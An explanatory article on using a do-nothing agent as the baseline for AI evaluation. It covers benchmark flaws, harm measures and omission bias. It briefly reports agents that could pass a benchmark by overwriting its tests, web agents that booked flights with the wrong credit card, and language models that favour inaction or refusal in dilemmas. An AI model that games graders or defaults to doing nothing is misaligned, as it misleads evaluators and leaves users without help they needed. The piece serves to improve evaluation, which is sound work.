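# Using the do-nothing agent as the bar an AI system must clear

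## What it means to compare an AI system with doing nothing

A do-nothing agent is a policy that never acts or answers. An evaluator runs it through the same test as the AI system being judged and compares their scores. If the system scores lower, it has made things worse, on that test, than leaving them alone would have. Researchers use this comparison in reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards), in tests of language-model agents and in theoretical work on AI safety. Medicine has a similar comparison, in which the alternative is treating nobody.

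*τ-bench* (2024) tests how AI agents deal with the customers of a simulated airline or shop. The best model in the original results, OpenAI's GPT-4o, solved 35.2% of the airline tasks. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent returning empty responses passed 38%. Empty responses are not better customer service than GPT-4o's, so there was a problem with the test, the GPT-4o agent, or both, and readers could not have detected it from the 35.2% score alone.

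### Agents, policies and the no-op

An agent is whatever chooses the actions, and the environment is whatever responds to them. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares an agent to a single rat in a maze, with the maze as its environment. In the airline test, the agent is a language model plus the software that lets it look up and change bookings. The environment is the booking database and a simulated customer.

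A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines it as a function that takes the history of every state and action so far and returns a probability for each action the agent could take next. Under this definition, a policy doesn't have to be clever or even use the history.

Many environments include a no-op (short for "no operation"), an action that does nothing for one time step. In a grid world, where an agent moves one square at a time, the no-op is "stay". An agent may have good reason to choose the no-op for nine steps and act on the tenth, but the do-nothing agent chooses it at every step, whatever it observes. In a test made of conversations, it returns an empty or fixed reply to each message. The environment still changes as flights leave and other people keep working, so the do-nothing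 agent can end up with a good or terrible result without having contributed to it.

Running a do-nothing agent is also slightly different from deploying no agent. If the airline installs a silent chatbot, its customers get no reply, but without the chatbot, staff would answer them as before. Marklund and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by giving their model a separate rule for how the environment changes when nobody deploys an agent, and they call the resulting value the baseline value.

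### Other things to compare with

A score is hard to interpret without a comparison. In Patterson and colleagues' first example, a program learns a maze and ends up close to the best possible route. They can see that it did well, but they cannot say whether it learned quickly, because they have no comparators. Doing nothing is one of several possible comparators, and evaluators often use a different one.

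Comparison with a random agent, which picks each action by chance, shows whether a system has learned anything. A well-known scale for game-playing programs, which Marklund and colleagues trace to a 2015 paper by Mnih and others, puts random play at 0 and a human player at 1. Neither random play nor doing nothing involves any skill, but a random agent can score far below a do-nothing agent in environments where random actions wreck everything. Sometimes the two score about the same. In Minecraft, a game about building things out of blocks, an agent pressing buttons at random would barely disturb a city that somebody else had built. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), used the best result available to an "uninformed" policy, such as a randomly initialised neural network, as its stand-in for value before any AI arrives. The later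 paper models the absence of the agent directly, which seems better because the stand-in is accurate only if uninformed actions do little harm.

For anyone deciding whether to switch to an AI system, the relevant comparison is current practice, meaning whatever people do today, including their existing software and their mistakes. If an idle AI system hands each case back to the people who used to handle such cases, doing nothing is the same as current practice. Marklund and colleagues mention a similar proposal by the researcher Vanessa Kosoy, in which the baseline is an agent that delegates to a human at every step. If the idle system instead leaves cases unattended, doing nothing can be very different from current practice.

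Comparing a system with a human expert measures its skill but is a poor guide to whether it is worth having. A mediocre translator is useful to a traveller who has no other, and a system that matches experts on most cases could still do great damage on the rest. Comparing a system with the best possible result shows how much room for improvement remains, and most definitions of "regret" in reinforcement learning measure this gap. Marklund and colleagues object that the gap doesn't distinguish a merely imperfect system from a harmful one. Suppose the best possible score is 100 and a system gets 60. The gap is 40 whether doing nothing gets 20, in which case the system is a large improvement, or 80, in which case it has made things worse.

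### The difference and its sign

The comparison comes down to one subtraction:

Δ = V(system) − V(doing nothing)

V is the expected value of what happens, averaged over the cases the system might encounter and judged by the preferences of the people it is meant to serve. The system has helped if Δ is positive and done harm on balance if Δ is negative.

Subtracting the do-nothing agent's score from every system's score does not change their ranking, but it shows which systems do better than doing nothing. Even the top-ranked system may do worse. A leaderboard without this comparison always ranks a system first, even when every system on it does damage.

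The sign of Δ matters more than its size, partly because the decision is usually whether to switch a system on, and partly because the units of V are arbitrary. Doubling every reward doubles Δ, and adding ten points to every total leaves Δ unchanged, but neither changes its sign. So a Δ of 40 on one test can't be compared with a Δ of 4 on another without much more information, but a negative Δ on either test means the system did worse than doing nothing.

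The size of Δ matters as well as its sign. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a robot that knocks over a vase, which is worse than having no robot but not a catastrophe. They use a second, much lower reference value to measure how bad an outcome is. Size also matters because a Δ close to zero, estimated from a few dozen tasks, may have the wrong sign due to sampling error.

### Three uses of the bar

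Evaluators use the do-nothing agent to check whether a test is sound, to set the zero point of a scoring scale, and to decide whether a system should go into service. It helps to distinguish these uses because a high score for doing nothing can be evidence of a flawed test or a reason not to deploy the system.

Running a do-nothing agent can check the test itself. If the tasks are supposed to require work, an agent that does no work should fail them. *MultiVerse* (2026), a recent test of agents that use software tools, reports that an agent that gives one fixed, uninformative reply and calls no tools passes 0 of 397 validation tasks. Few earlier tests reported such a result. Zhu and colleagues' checklist for this kind of benchmark has separate items for reporting a non-AI baseline, such as human performance, and reporting a trivial agent's results. They credited WebArena (web browsing), Cybench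 (computer security) and BIRD (database queries) with reporting human results but not a trivial agent's, even though a trivial agent is much easier to test than people are.

Power grids provide the clearest case of a scale built around doing nothing. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*, describe a contest in which agents keep a simulated electricity network running for a week, in five-minute steps. The organisers fixed four points on the scale:

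- −100 for an immediate blackout
- 0 for the score of the do-nothing agent
- 80 for completing the week
- 100 for completing it with a further 20% saving in operating costs

The organisers' expert system scored about 25, and the winner of one of the two tracks scored 59.26. These scores show that both beat doing nothing, but the gaps are harder to interpret. The organisers rescaled costs to fit fixed marks, so a point below zero may not represent the same amount of money as a point above 80. For entrants to a later edition, *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) describes a positive score as "already pretty good".

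A score of 5 on this scale is pretty good for a contest entry. But real networks have human operators who intervene when lines overload, so that score wouldn't justify replacing them with the agent. A positive Δ is necessary for deployment but often far from sufficient. Δ also has to include what the system costs to run and what happens to the cases it gets wrong, and contest scores may leave out either.

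*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) includes a point at zero accuracy and zero cost in its charts of accuracy against cost, because one can always choose not to deploy an agent. This is sensible, but it assumes that doing nothing scores zero. On the original airline tasks, the empty-response agent scores 38% at almost no cost, and a chart that included this result would make some more expensive agents look like poor value.

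### How a raw score can hide damage

Most tests of agents count successes, so they treat all failures alike. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web-agent benchmarks give the same zero to an agent that abstains (declines to answer) and to one that leaks the user's credit card details while attempting the task. When they searched agents' logs, they found that agents had booked flights with the wrong credit card.

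An invented example shows how this can change a ranking. Three systems each receive 100 customer requests. A system scores 1 point for completing a request and 0 for leaving it alone, because the customer then rings the airline and a member of staff deals with it. It loses 5 points for a harmful error, such as cancelling the wrong ticket.

| System | Completed (raw score) | Left alone | Harmful errors | Value | Difference from doing nothing |
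|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 10 | 20 | −30 | −30 |
| B | 55 | 40 | 5 | +30 | +30 |
| C | 40 | 59 | 1 | +35 | +35 |
| Do-nothing agent | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

System A has the highest raw score by a comfortable margin, and the do-nothing agent has the lowest. Ranking the three by value reverses the order, and A is the only one the airline should refuse to install even for free. The raw score was accurate for what it measured, but it did not account for the twenty customers with the wrong ticket.

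The result depends on the penalty for a harmful error, which someone has to choose. System A ties with doing nothing when the penalty is 3.5 points (70 ÷ 20). At a penalty of 3 points, all three systems beat doing nothing, and B overtakes C for first place. Two people who agree on every test result can therefore disagree about whether A should run because they chose different penalties, and further testing won't settle that disagreement.

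### When doing nothing is the dangerous option

The table also assumes that neglecting a request loses no points, and this assumption causes the most trouble in practice. Suppose that every customer has a flight leaving within the hour and no member of staff is free to help, so each neglected request now loses 1 point. The do-nothing agent falls to −100, while A, B and C score −40, −10 and −24. All three totals are negative, but they are far better than doing nothing, by 60, 90 and 76 points. System A behaves exactly as it did before, but it has gone from unacceptable to useful because the alternative got worse. That change happens at a fairly modest penalty of one third of a point per neglected request.

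Doing nothing is harmless in some tasks and dangerous in others. When a customer asks to change a ticket that the rules do not allow anyone to change, leaving the booking alone is correct and does no harm. On a power grid, inaction is unsafe. Marot and colleagues explain that a line disconnects automatically if it stays overloaded for too long, which can set off a cascade of failures and end in a blackout. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) reports that the do-nothing agent survived a median of 229 time steps on the test environment of the contest's 2022 edition, against 988 to 1,263 for the five active agents. All five scored well above it, but the scoring scale still runs down to −100 because an agent that switches the wrong things can black out the network sooner than doing nothing would.

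Inaction can also make a system look good if an evaluator counts only harm. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) studies agents that operate a phone for a user, and sorts their behaviour at a decisive moment into safe actions, unsafe actions and failures to produce any relevant action. In a subset of 200 cases, the researchers removed the screenshots that the agents relied on. Unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, mainly because the agents became more like the do-nothing agent. Failures to act rose from 35.3% to 77.0%, so the share of safe, relevant actions must have dropped from about 52% to about 19%.

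## Deciding what doing nothing is and whether it is safe

Before comparing a system with doing nothing, an evaluator has to decide what "nothing" means. It can mean that nobody deployed the system, that the system is running but passive, that it stopped partway through a job, or that it handed the job to someone else. The outcomes of these can differ enough that the same system does better than one baseline and worse than another.

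### Four meanings of "nothing"

If nobody deploys the system, current practice continues. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) applies this default to a tool that narrows down the possible answers for a human expert. Without the tool, the expert works alone, so the tool can do harm only in cases that the expert would have got right without it. The user sets a limit on average harm, and the method looks for settings that keep the tool below it.

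A passive system is switched on but takes the no-op action at every step, like the airline's silent chatbot. Running such a system has the same result as never deploying it only if installing it displaced nobody.

Stopping midway differs from never starting because the system has already changed things. Suppose an agent is moving a company's files to a new server and quits after half of them. The files are now in two places, and staff may not know which copy is current. People who ask whether they can safely switch an agent off are asking about stopping midway, and the answer depends on when they do it. Researchers who penalise side effects must similarly decide when the imagined inaction begins.

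A system that hands over a case must at least alert the fallback (the person, rule or process that takes the case instead), and handing over takes time. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, describe an autonomous car that gives its driver 10 seconds to take control. The car detects a stationary car that it will hit within 8 seconds, so an alert that gives the driver 10 seconds comes too late.

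Software agents often have an option that is close to doing nothing. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proposes a way to price the risk of each action an agent takes, and compares the action with a "safe default". The safe default for sending an email is saving a draft, for paying an invoice it is drafting the payment for approval, and for deleting a database table it is logging the proposed change. Each keeps the purpose of the original action while committing the user to as little as possible. These seem like sensible defaults, but they rely on somebody reading the drafts, because an email draft that nobody reads is never sent.

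### From a definition to a prediction

The evaluator's first step, before any scoring, has four parts:

1. Choose the meaning of "nothing" that matches the decision. A buyer usually needs "never deployed", and someone designing an off switch needs "stops midway".
2. Name the fallback. "Staff will deal with it" is too vague if the staff go home at six.
3. Project what happens over a stated period, including the fallback's own mistakes and costs.
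4. Write all this down before seeing the system's results.

The best evidence for the projection is usually a record of what happened before the system was introduced, or a trial in which the system stays off for some cases. Chen also allows simulators and estimates from logs. The period it covers matters because neglect often does little harm at first. An unrepaired dripping pipe does hardly any damage in an hour but may bring down a ceiling in a month.

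The fourth part is needed because the result depends on what counts as doing nothing. Suppose a customer service system resolves 45 requests in 100, the staff it would replace resolve 60, and a silent chatbot resolves none. A vendor who counts the silent chatbot as doing nothing can truthfully report that the system beats it by 45 requests, while a critic who counts keeping the staff as doing nothing can truthfully report that the system falls short by 15. If they choose the comparison after seeing the results, each will choose the one that suits them. Chen deals with this by writing the safe default into the contract. The price of an action is its risk minus the risk of its default, so an operator who could choose the default afterwards would choose a risky one to lower the price.

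Fixing the comparison early can also prevent disputes like one that Beckers and colleagues describe. A hospital uses an AI system that is more accurate overall than human doctors at finding brain tumours, but it misses an operable tumour and the patient dies. The family and the hospital agree that a human doctor would probably have caught it. The family compares the death with what would have happened under a human doctor, while the hospital argues that using the system was the best policy available and that only outcomes possible under that policy are relevant. More medical evidence won't settle the dispute, because they disagree about which comparison to use.

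### When inaction is safe

Doing nothing is safe when the environment is stable, a competent fallback is available, and there will still be time to act later. Not all three are always necessary. A slow fallback is good enough if nothing is changing, and a very fast one can make up for an unstable environment. As a rough test, doing nothing is safe if the fallback can notice the problem, get there and fix it before the damage occurs. A car fails this test if it will crash in 8 seconds but gives its driver 10 seconds to take over.

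Doing nothing becomes harmful when a task needs continuous control, because leaving a valve or a steering wheel at its last setting is right only for a moment. With a deadline, the harm comes all at once. A tax return can wait until the due date without harm, but filing it even a day late is much worse. Some problems, such as an infection or a leaking roof, get worse if left alone. In all these cases, doing nothing is more harmful if no one else is watching, because then the fallback never starts.

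An office cleaning robot can safely do nothing, because dirt builds up slowly, a caretaker can mop instead, and the cleaning can wait a day. The exception is stopping midway through a job, which might leave a wet floor and a bucket in front of the fire exit.

In an invented example, a chemical plant runs unattended at night, and an AI system has replaced the thermostat that controlled the cooling. Without cooling, the mixture warms by 2°C a minute and becomes dangerous after warming by 40°C, which takes 20 minutes. The engineer on call lives 30 minutes away.

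| Meaning of "nothing" | Cleaning robot in an office | Cooling controller at an unattended plant |
|---|---|---|
| Never deployed | The caretaker mops, as before | The thermostat controls the cooling, as before |
| Present but passive | The floor stays dirty until someone notices | The mixture becomes dangerous after 20 minutes |
| Stops midway | Possibly a wet floor and a blocked exit | Depends on the stage, and worst while the reaction is fastest |
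| Hands over | The caretaker gets a message and mops | The engineer arrives 10 minutes too late |

Doing nothing is safe at the plant only if the controller is never deployed, and that option is gone once the thermostat has been removed. An evaluator who used "never deployed" to decide whether the controller may go silent at night would get the answer badly wrong. The plant could make inaction safe by installing an automatic shutdown that floods the tank's outer jacket with cold water within a minute, but each shutdown might ruin a batch. So the evaluator needs to estimate both the danger that remains with this fallback and the cost of using it.

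### The value of waiting

So far the choice has been between acting and never acting, but a system can often wait and decide later. Waiting has what economists call option value if the action is hard to undo and better information is coming.

Suppose the cleaning robot finds a box of papers beside a bin, and there is a 97% chance that the papers are rubbish. Throwing away rubbish earns 1 point, and throwing away papers that somebody needs loses 20 points. Throwing the papers away now is worth 0.97 − 0.03 × 20 = 0.37 points on average, compared with 0 points for leaving the box there forever. But the robot could also leave the box overnight and ask its owner in the morning. If the delay loses 0.1 points and the owner knows the answer, waiting is worth 0.97 − 0.1 = 0.87 points. Throwing the papers away now would therefore be a mistake, even though it clears the do-nothing bar.

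In this example, waiting is better if the delay loses less than 0.6 points, the expected loss from throwing away something important (0.03 × 20). If the box were full of old fish, acting now might be right. Waiting is also worthless if nobody will look at the box tomorrow, or if the robot won't know any more by then.

The same reasoning favours Chen's drafts, since a user can send a draft later but can't unsend an email. Chen proves that, under certain conditions, an action deserves an extra penalty relative to its safe default if it might cause an additional loss that no later step can repair. Irreversible actions aren't always bad, but this result does mean that an evaluator should include "wait and ask" among the alternatives whenever it was available.

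### How far below the bar

If the evaluator defines doing nothing as never deploying the system, the projection estimates the baseline value. Marklund and colleagues call performance below this baseline detrimental. They need a second, lower reference value to distinguish minor harm, such as a broken vase, from catastrophic harm, such as a flattened city.

They reject the obvious candidate for this second value, the worst possible outcome, because reaching it would take an agent that was both capable and malicious. They worry about agents that pursue some other goal and do damage as a by-product, much as people who clear a rainforest harm its animals without meaning to.

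Marklund and colleagues instead use "orthogonal value", which is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. Formally, it is the expected value of a random sequence of states that is independent of human preferences and has the simplest possible distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. For example, they model the world of Minecraft as a billion cells, each with 440 possible contents. A very short program can choose the contents of every cell at random. The result would almost certainly contain no parks or buildings, so a designer who had spent years on a city would have lost everything. It would also contain none of the giant spider-shaped buildings that a designer with a phobia of spiders would hate most, so orthogonal value is far better than the worst case.

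The degree of catastrophe, η, runs from 0 to 1. Performance V is η-catastrophic if

V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value)

This means the agent has wiped out at least a fraction η of the gap between the baseline value and the orthogonal value. Marklund and colleagues calculate this for a 48-by-48 grid with one good location and one bad one. People have already moved the state close to the good location. With no agent deployed, they keep moving it closer, with an 80% chance of a step each turn. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from the improvements still to come. The orthogonal value is 0. An agent that scores 7 is therefore detrimental but has wiped out only about a tenth of the gap, while one that scores 0 has wiped out all of it.

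The grid results also depend heavily on what "nothing" means. In this model, a deployed agent's moves replace the human ones, so an agent that always chooses "stay" would freeze the state where it began and collect 4.1. Never deploying it would give 7.8. The passive agent is therefore detrimental, and its value is 47% of the way from that of never deploying it to orthogonal value. This is an extreme case, since few real systems stop everybody else from working, but a silent chatbot that has replaced staff has the same problem on a smaller scale.

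The scale only makes sense if the baseline value is above the orthogonal value. Marklund and colleagues expect this in realistic settings and describe the exceptions as contrived, such as a case where human activity is making things steadily worse. That seems reasonable for the world as a whole. But for a single failing company or polluted river, the projected future without the system could easily be terrible, and then a system can beat the baseline value and still leave the company or river in a terrible state.

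A more serious limitation is that all these values are averages, which the designer calculates in advance. An agent on the same grid could score 9 in 99 runs out of 100 and lose everything in the other, scoring 0. Its average would still be 8.91, well above 7.8. An evaluator has to compare individual cases to find out who or what such a system has damaged.

### Counting the people a system made worse off

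Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, give a way to do this. They compare what happened to a person with what would have happened to the same person under a default action. If the person would have been better off under the default, the shortfall is harm. If the person would have been worse off, the difference is benefit. Averaging over everyone gives

expected benefit − expected harm = V(action) − V(default action)

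When the default is doing nothing, the right-hand side is the Δ from the previous section, so two actions can have the same Δ but cause very different amounts of harm.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 has a 60% chance of curing a patient and otherwise has no effect, so the disease runs its usual course. Treatment 2 cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. For 100 patients the results are:

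| | Recover | Would have died untreated but recover | Would have recovered untreated but die | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 80 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Treatment 2 | 80 | 40 | 10 | 30 |

Under Treatment 1, 60 of 100 patients are cured and half of the remaining 40 recover anyway, so 80 recover in total. None of the patients who die would have recovered without treatment. Under Treatment 2, 80 patients also recover, but the treatment kills the other 20, half of whom would have recovered without it. Richens and colleagues put the expected harm of Treatment 2 at 0.1 per patient, against 0 for Treatment 1. An AI system that maximised the recovery rate would rate the two treatments equally.

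The figure of 10 deaths depends on the assumption, in Richens and colleagues' model, that the allergy is unrelated to whether a patient would have recovered untreated. A trial can't check this directly, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. If the allergy occurred only in patients who would have died anyway, Treatment 2 would harm no one. If it occurred only in patients who would have recovered, it would harm 20. Recovery rates of 50% and 80% fit either case, so deciding between them requires knowing how the disease and the drug work.

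*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that observers can't infer from behaviour alone how much harm an AI system expects its decisions to do. In one example, two internal models of a disease produce the same behaviour on ordinary patients but favour opposite treatments for patients who also take a blood pressure drug. An evaluator who sees a system hold back therefore shouldn't assume it did so because it foresaw the harm.

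To make an agent avoid harm, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty, λ times the harm, from the value of each outcome. At λ = 0, harm doesn't affect the agent's choice, but any λ above 0 is enough to make it prefer Treatment 1. If Treatment 1 is unavailable, Treatment 2 is worth 80 − 10λ per 100 patients against 50 for no treatment, so it beats doing nothing until λ reaches 3. Avoiding harm can mean giving up very little benefit. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, with a dose of zero as the default, lowering the dose slightly from the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%.

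### Choosing the default

The default action doesn't have to be doing nothing. In another of Richens and colleagues' examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a highly uncertain return of $100. The default for her AI assistant is to leave the investment alone. The assistant could also multiply the stake, make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant built to avoid risk never takes the free $10, whatever its level of risk aversion, and it cancels if that level is high enough. Cancelling is an action, though it looks cautious, and it costs Alice money whenever her investment would have done well. An assistant that avoids harm relative to the default never cancels.

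The right default also depends on who is acting. A bystander who doesn't treat a sick stranger has failed to help but, by this measure, hasn't done harm, because not treating is the bystander's default. For a doctor whose guidelines require Treatment 1, the default is to give it. If the doctor leaves 100 patients untreated, 30 die who would have lived with treatment, and these deaths count as harm. The patients' outcomes are the same in both cases, but only the doctor has a duty to treat, and the definition takes that duty as an input.

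Beckers and colleagues prefer to measure harm against a default level of wellbeing rather than a default action. For them, an event harms someone if it leaves them below that level and if some alternative event would have led to a better outcome, in a precise causal sense. A waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States, where waiters normally expect one, but not in a European country where they don't. Beckers and colleagues object that under Richens and colleagues' definition the default action can never be harmful. If a doctor's default is to follow the guidelines, and doing so gives a patient a terrible allergic reaction, the measured harm is zero even though the doctor clearly harmed the patient.

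Richens and colleagues answer that an action is harmless only when compared with itself, and that comparing the drug with no drug shows the harm it did. They also object that the quantitative version of Beckers and colleagues' account finds Treatment 1 harmful. That version compares each outcome with the best alternative for that patient, and some patients who die under Treatment 1 would have survived on Treatment 2 (16 in 100 in the model above). Most doctors would call Treatment 1 less effective for those patients, not harmful to them.

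A default action is easier for an evaluator to work with because the evaluator can run it and record the results. But the comparison can still go wrong, as Beckers and colleagues' example of an autonomous car shows. The car swerves into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob. If it had done nothing, it would have hit a stationary car and injured him much more severely, so the swerve clears the do-nothing bar. Bob says he could have steered around the obstacle unhurt if the car had alerted him. If he is right, doing nothing was too easy a comparison, because the manufacturer had left out the best option, which was to alert him.

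### Whether harm by omission counts equally

Richens and colleagues propose a penalty that gives extra weight to harm but not to failing to help, unless helping was the default. Philosophers have long argued about whether that difference is justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives examples of what depends on the answer. If doing harm is no worse than allowing it, there is no moral objection to active euthanasia wherever passive euthanasia is permissible, and there should be an outcry over the millions of children whom richer people fail to save from malnutrition and measles. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, reject the moral distinction between doing and allowing harm, while almost all of their opponents accept it.

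The case for giving equal weight to deaths a system causes and deaths it allows is that the victim dies either way. Unequal weights also reward passivity, because a system that lets fifty people die would look better than one that saves forty of them and accidentally kills one of the others. Probably the best reply is the philosopher Warren Quinn's argument that if totals alone decided what others may do to a person, that person's body would not really belong to them. Patients who would have recovered can reasonably object to dying so that the average improves. The philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder answered that this doesn't explain why people should have special protection against harm rather than, say, neglect.

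Psychologists have studied whether people are biased towards inaction. In 1990 Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that prevented it but caused some deaths. Any vaccine that killed fewer than 10 in 10,000 would reduce total deaths, but many participants would accept only a much lower number. This preference for harm through inaction, even when it is the larger harm, is known as omission bias. *Omission bias and pertussis vaccination* (1994) looked for it in real decisions about the whooping cough vaccine. Of 103 survey respondents, 43 had refused the vaccine for their children or said they would. This group was more likely than the other respondents to show omission bias, even after the researchers allowed for how dangerous respondents believed the vaccine to be.

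The survey's response rate was only 52%, so it is fairly weak evidence about parents in general. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, dispute the whole line of research, arguing that the vaccination studies don't establish an omission bias. Calling the preference a "bias" also assumes that doing harm is no worse than allowing it. If it is worse, people who demand a safer vaccine than the death count requires are not making an error.

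Language models can have the same tendency. *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared how several models and a representative US sample of 285 people answered 22 dilemmas. In the moral dilemmas, which set costs and benefits against moral rules, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more than the people. Another study with 490 people replicated the result. All the models except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so rephrasing a question could reverse their advice. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may behave differently. An evaluator can test for this by asking each question twice, once with "yes" meaning to act and once with "yes" meaning to do nothing.

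An evaluator can leave the moral question open by reporting benefit and harm separately, as in the treatment table, so that readers can apply their own λ. Someone who counts acts and omissions equally will set λ to 0 and look only at the net gain. A regulator might choose 3 or more, and then Treatment 2 is no better than leaving patients alone.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, contains a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as never helping anyone build a biological weapon. These restrict what Claude itself does and don't oblige it to stop other people. Claude can therefore always comply with all of them by refusing, which Anthropic describes as a null action. But Anthropic adds that refusing may conflict with Claude's other values, and that failing to help usually has a downside, even when that downside is worth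 accepting. If a parent asks what to do about a child who has just swallowed bleach, refusing would break none of the prohibitions but could do the child serious harm.

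## Scoring the do-nothing agent on a benchmark

Once an evaluator has decided what counts as doing nothing, scoring the do-nothing agent on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with an automatic grader) is usually easy. The agent is a few lines of code that end each task as soon as it starts. It needs no language model, so a full run costs almost nothing.

### Running the agent

The evaluator changes the agent and leaves everything else alone:

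1. Use the same tasks, simulated users, time limits and grader as for any other agent.
2. Replace the agent with one that calls no tools and ends the task at once. If the software rejects an empty message, send one fixed, uninformative reply, as *MultiVerse* does.
3. Start each task in a fresh environment. If a language model does the grading, repeat the run, because its verdicts can vary.
4. List the tasks that the agent passed, and read each of them.

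Running the do-nothing agent is useful even for someone who has read the grader's code. In *Veritas*, which describes a system that writes graders automatically, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue that neither the code nor the leaderboard shows whether a grader works. They test graders on attempts that they already know to be right or wrong. Their basic rule is that the reference solution must pass and an attempt that does nothing must fail. Both checks are needed, because a broken grader that fails everything also gives the do-nothing agent a zero.

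Many graders follow this rule. The do-nothing agent failed every time on 138 of 140 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and the verdicts on the other two changed between repeats. It also failed all 72 usable tasks from two benchmarks of command-line work. Repeats matter more when the judge is a language model. When Zhang and colleagues gave one such judge identical input twice on a benchmark of 500 tasks, it changed its verdict on 72.

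If the do-nothing agent passes a task, either leaving things alone was the right result or the grader accepted unfinished work. The total score doesn't show which happened, so someone has to read the tasks.

### The τ-bench result

In τ-bench's airline tasks, the agent must follow a written policy. The grader compares the final database with the correct one. On some tasks it also searches the agent's messages for required text.

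Zhu and colleagues describe a task in which the customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the ticket and refuse if it is non-refundable. The correct final database is the same as the starting one, and the task requires no text, so an agent that does nothing passes.

Tasks like this make up 6% of the retail set and account for the do-nothing agent's 38% score on the airline set, where it passed 19 of 50 tasks. The GPT-4o agent scored 35% on the airline set, or between 17 and 18 tasks. The gap of less than two tasks is too small to show that the GPT-4o agent was worse than the do-nothing agent. But the GPT-4o agent must have failed some of the impossible requests, since passing all 19 would have given it at least 38%.

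τ-bench also measures reliability with a score called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k attempts. For an agent that sometimes fails, this score drops as k grows. The do-nothing agent behaves identically every time and stays at 38% for any k, so the stricter measure makes it look better by comparison.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a separate check of the retail grader. An empty record passed 5 of 115 tasks (4.3%), slightly below Zhu and colleagues' figure and for the same reason. The grader worked properly when it had something to check. A successful record scored 1, and the same record scored 0 after the researchers corrupted one database change or one required answer.

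Thirteen of the 26 runs on *TAU-bench Airline*, a Princeton leaderboard for these tasks, score below the do-nothing agent's 38%, including one that cost $140. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 56% in one run and 18% in another at the same setting, probably because the software around it differed. The lowest-scoring agent passed 5 of the 50 tasks (10%), so it failed at least 14 of the 19 that the do-nothing agent passes. Agents fail those tasks mainly by changing a booking that should have stayed as it was, although a crashed run might also count as a failure.

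*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examines where agents go wrong on τ-bench, separating steps that change the environment from steps that only read it. On the airline tasks, each additional error at a step that changes the environment cut the odds of success by up to 92%. A cut that large would lower a 50% chance of success to about 7%. The effect is partly due to τ-bench's grader, which mainly checks the database. But it explains how a do-nothing agent can do so well, because such an agent never takes a step that changes the environment.

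### Empty replies and the checklist

WebArena, which tests agents on copies of websites, has a different fault. Some of its questions have no answer, and the correct reply is "N/A". Zhu and colleagues found that the language model grading the replies accepted empty ones to these questions, and they put the do-nothing agent's pass rate at 4.4%. This is harder to defend than the τ-bench result, because leaving a non-refundable booking alone is at least the correct way to handle it, while an agent that gives an empty reply hasn't told the user that the question has no answer. The same grader also accepted a travel time of 45 minutes plus 8 minutes when the correct total was 63.

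Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist has 43 items. Some of them ask whether a task really requires the skill that the benchmark is supposed to measure, others whether passing really means success, and the rest concern reporting. Besides the item on reporting a trivial agent's score, three are particularly relevant to idle agents:

- The correct answer is complex enough that an agent can't guess it.
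- The correct final state is complex enough that an agent can't reach it by making trivial changes.
- The developers investigate odd results in early runs, such as agents that succeed only on the hard tasks.

τ-bench failed the first two of these because some of its tasks had an empty correct answer. Nine of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed reported no trivial agent. The tenth, GAIA, got credit for reporting the results of a search engine, which is a simple comparison but not an idle one.

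A do-nothing agent can't reveal faults that take some effort to exploit. Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that replied with the entire database, which raised the score from 38% to 40% on the airline tasks and from 6% to 9.6% on the retail tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% by overwriting the tests instead of doing any of the jobs. So it is worth testing a benchmark with several kinds of agent that don't do the tasks, including one that cheats.

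### Moving the zero point

If a benchmark gives marks for doing nothing, an evaluator can subtract them and stretch the remaining range:

rescaled score = (score − do-nothing score) ÷ (1 − do-nothing score)

An agent that ties with the do-nothing agent gets 0%, and a perfect agent still gets 100%. On the airline tasks, where the do-nothing agent scores 38%, GPT-4o's 35% becomes (0.35 − 0.38) ÷ 0.62, or about −5%. A score of 69% becomes 0.31 ÷ 0.62, or 50%. The top score on the Princeton leaderboard, 56%, becomes about 29%.

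Cohen's kappa, which measures how well two raters agree, has the same form as the formula above. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance instead of the do-nothing score. Both formulas are meant to avoid giving credit for results that require no skill.

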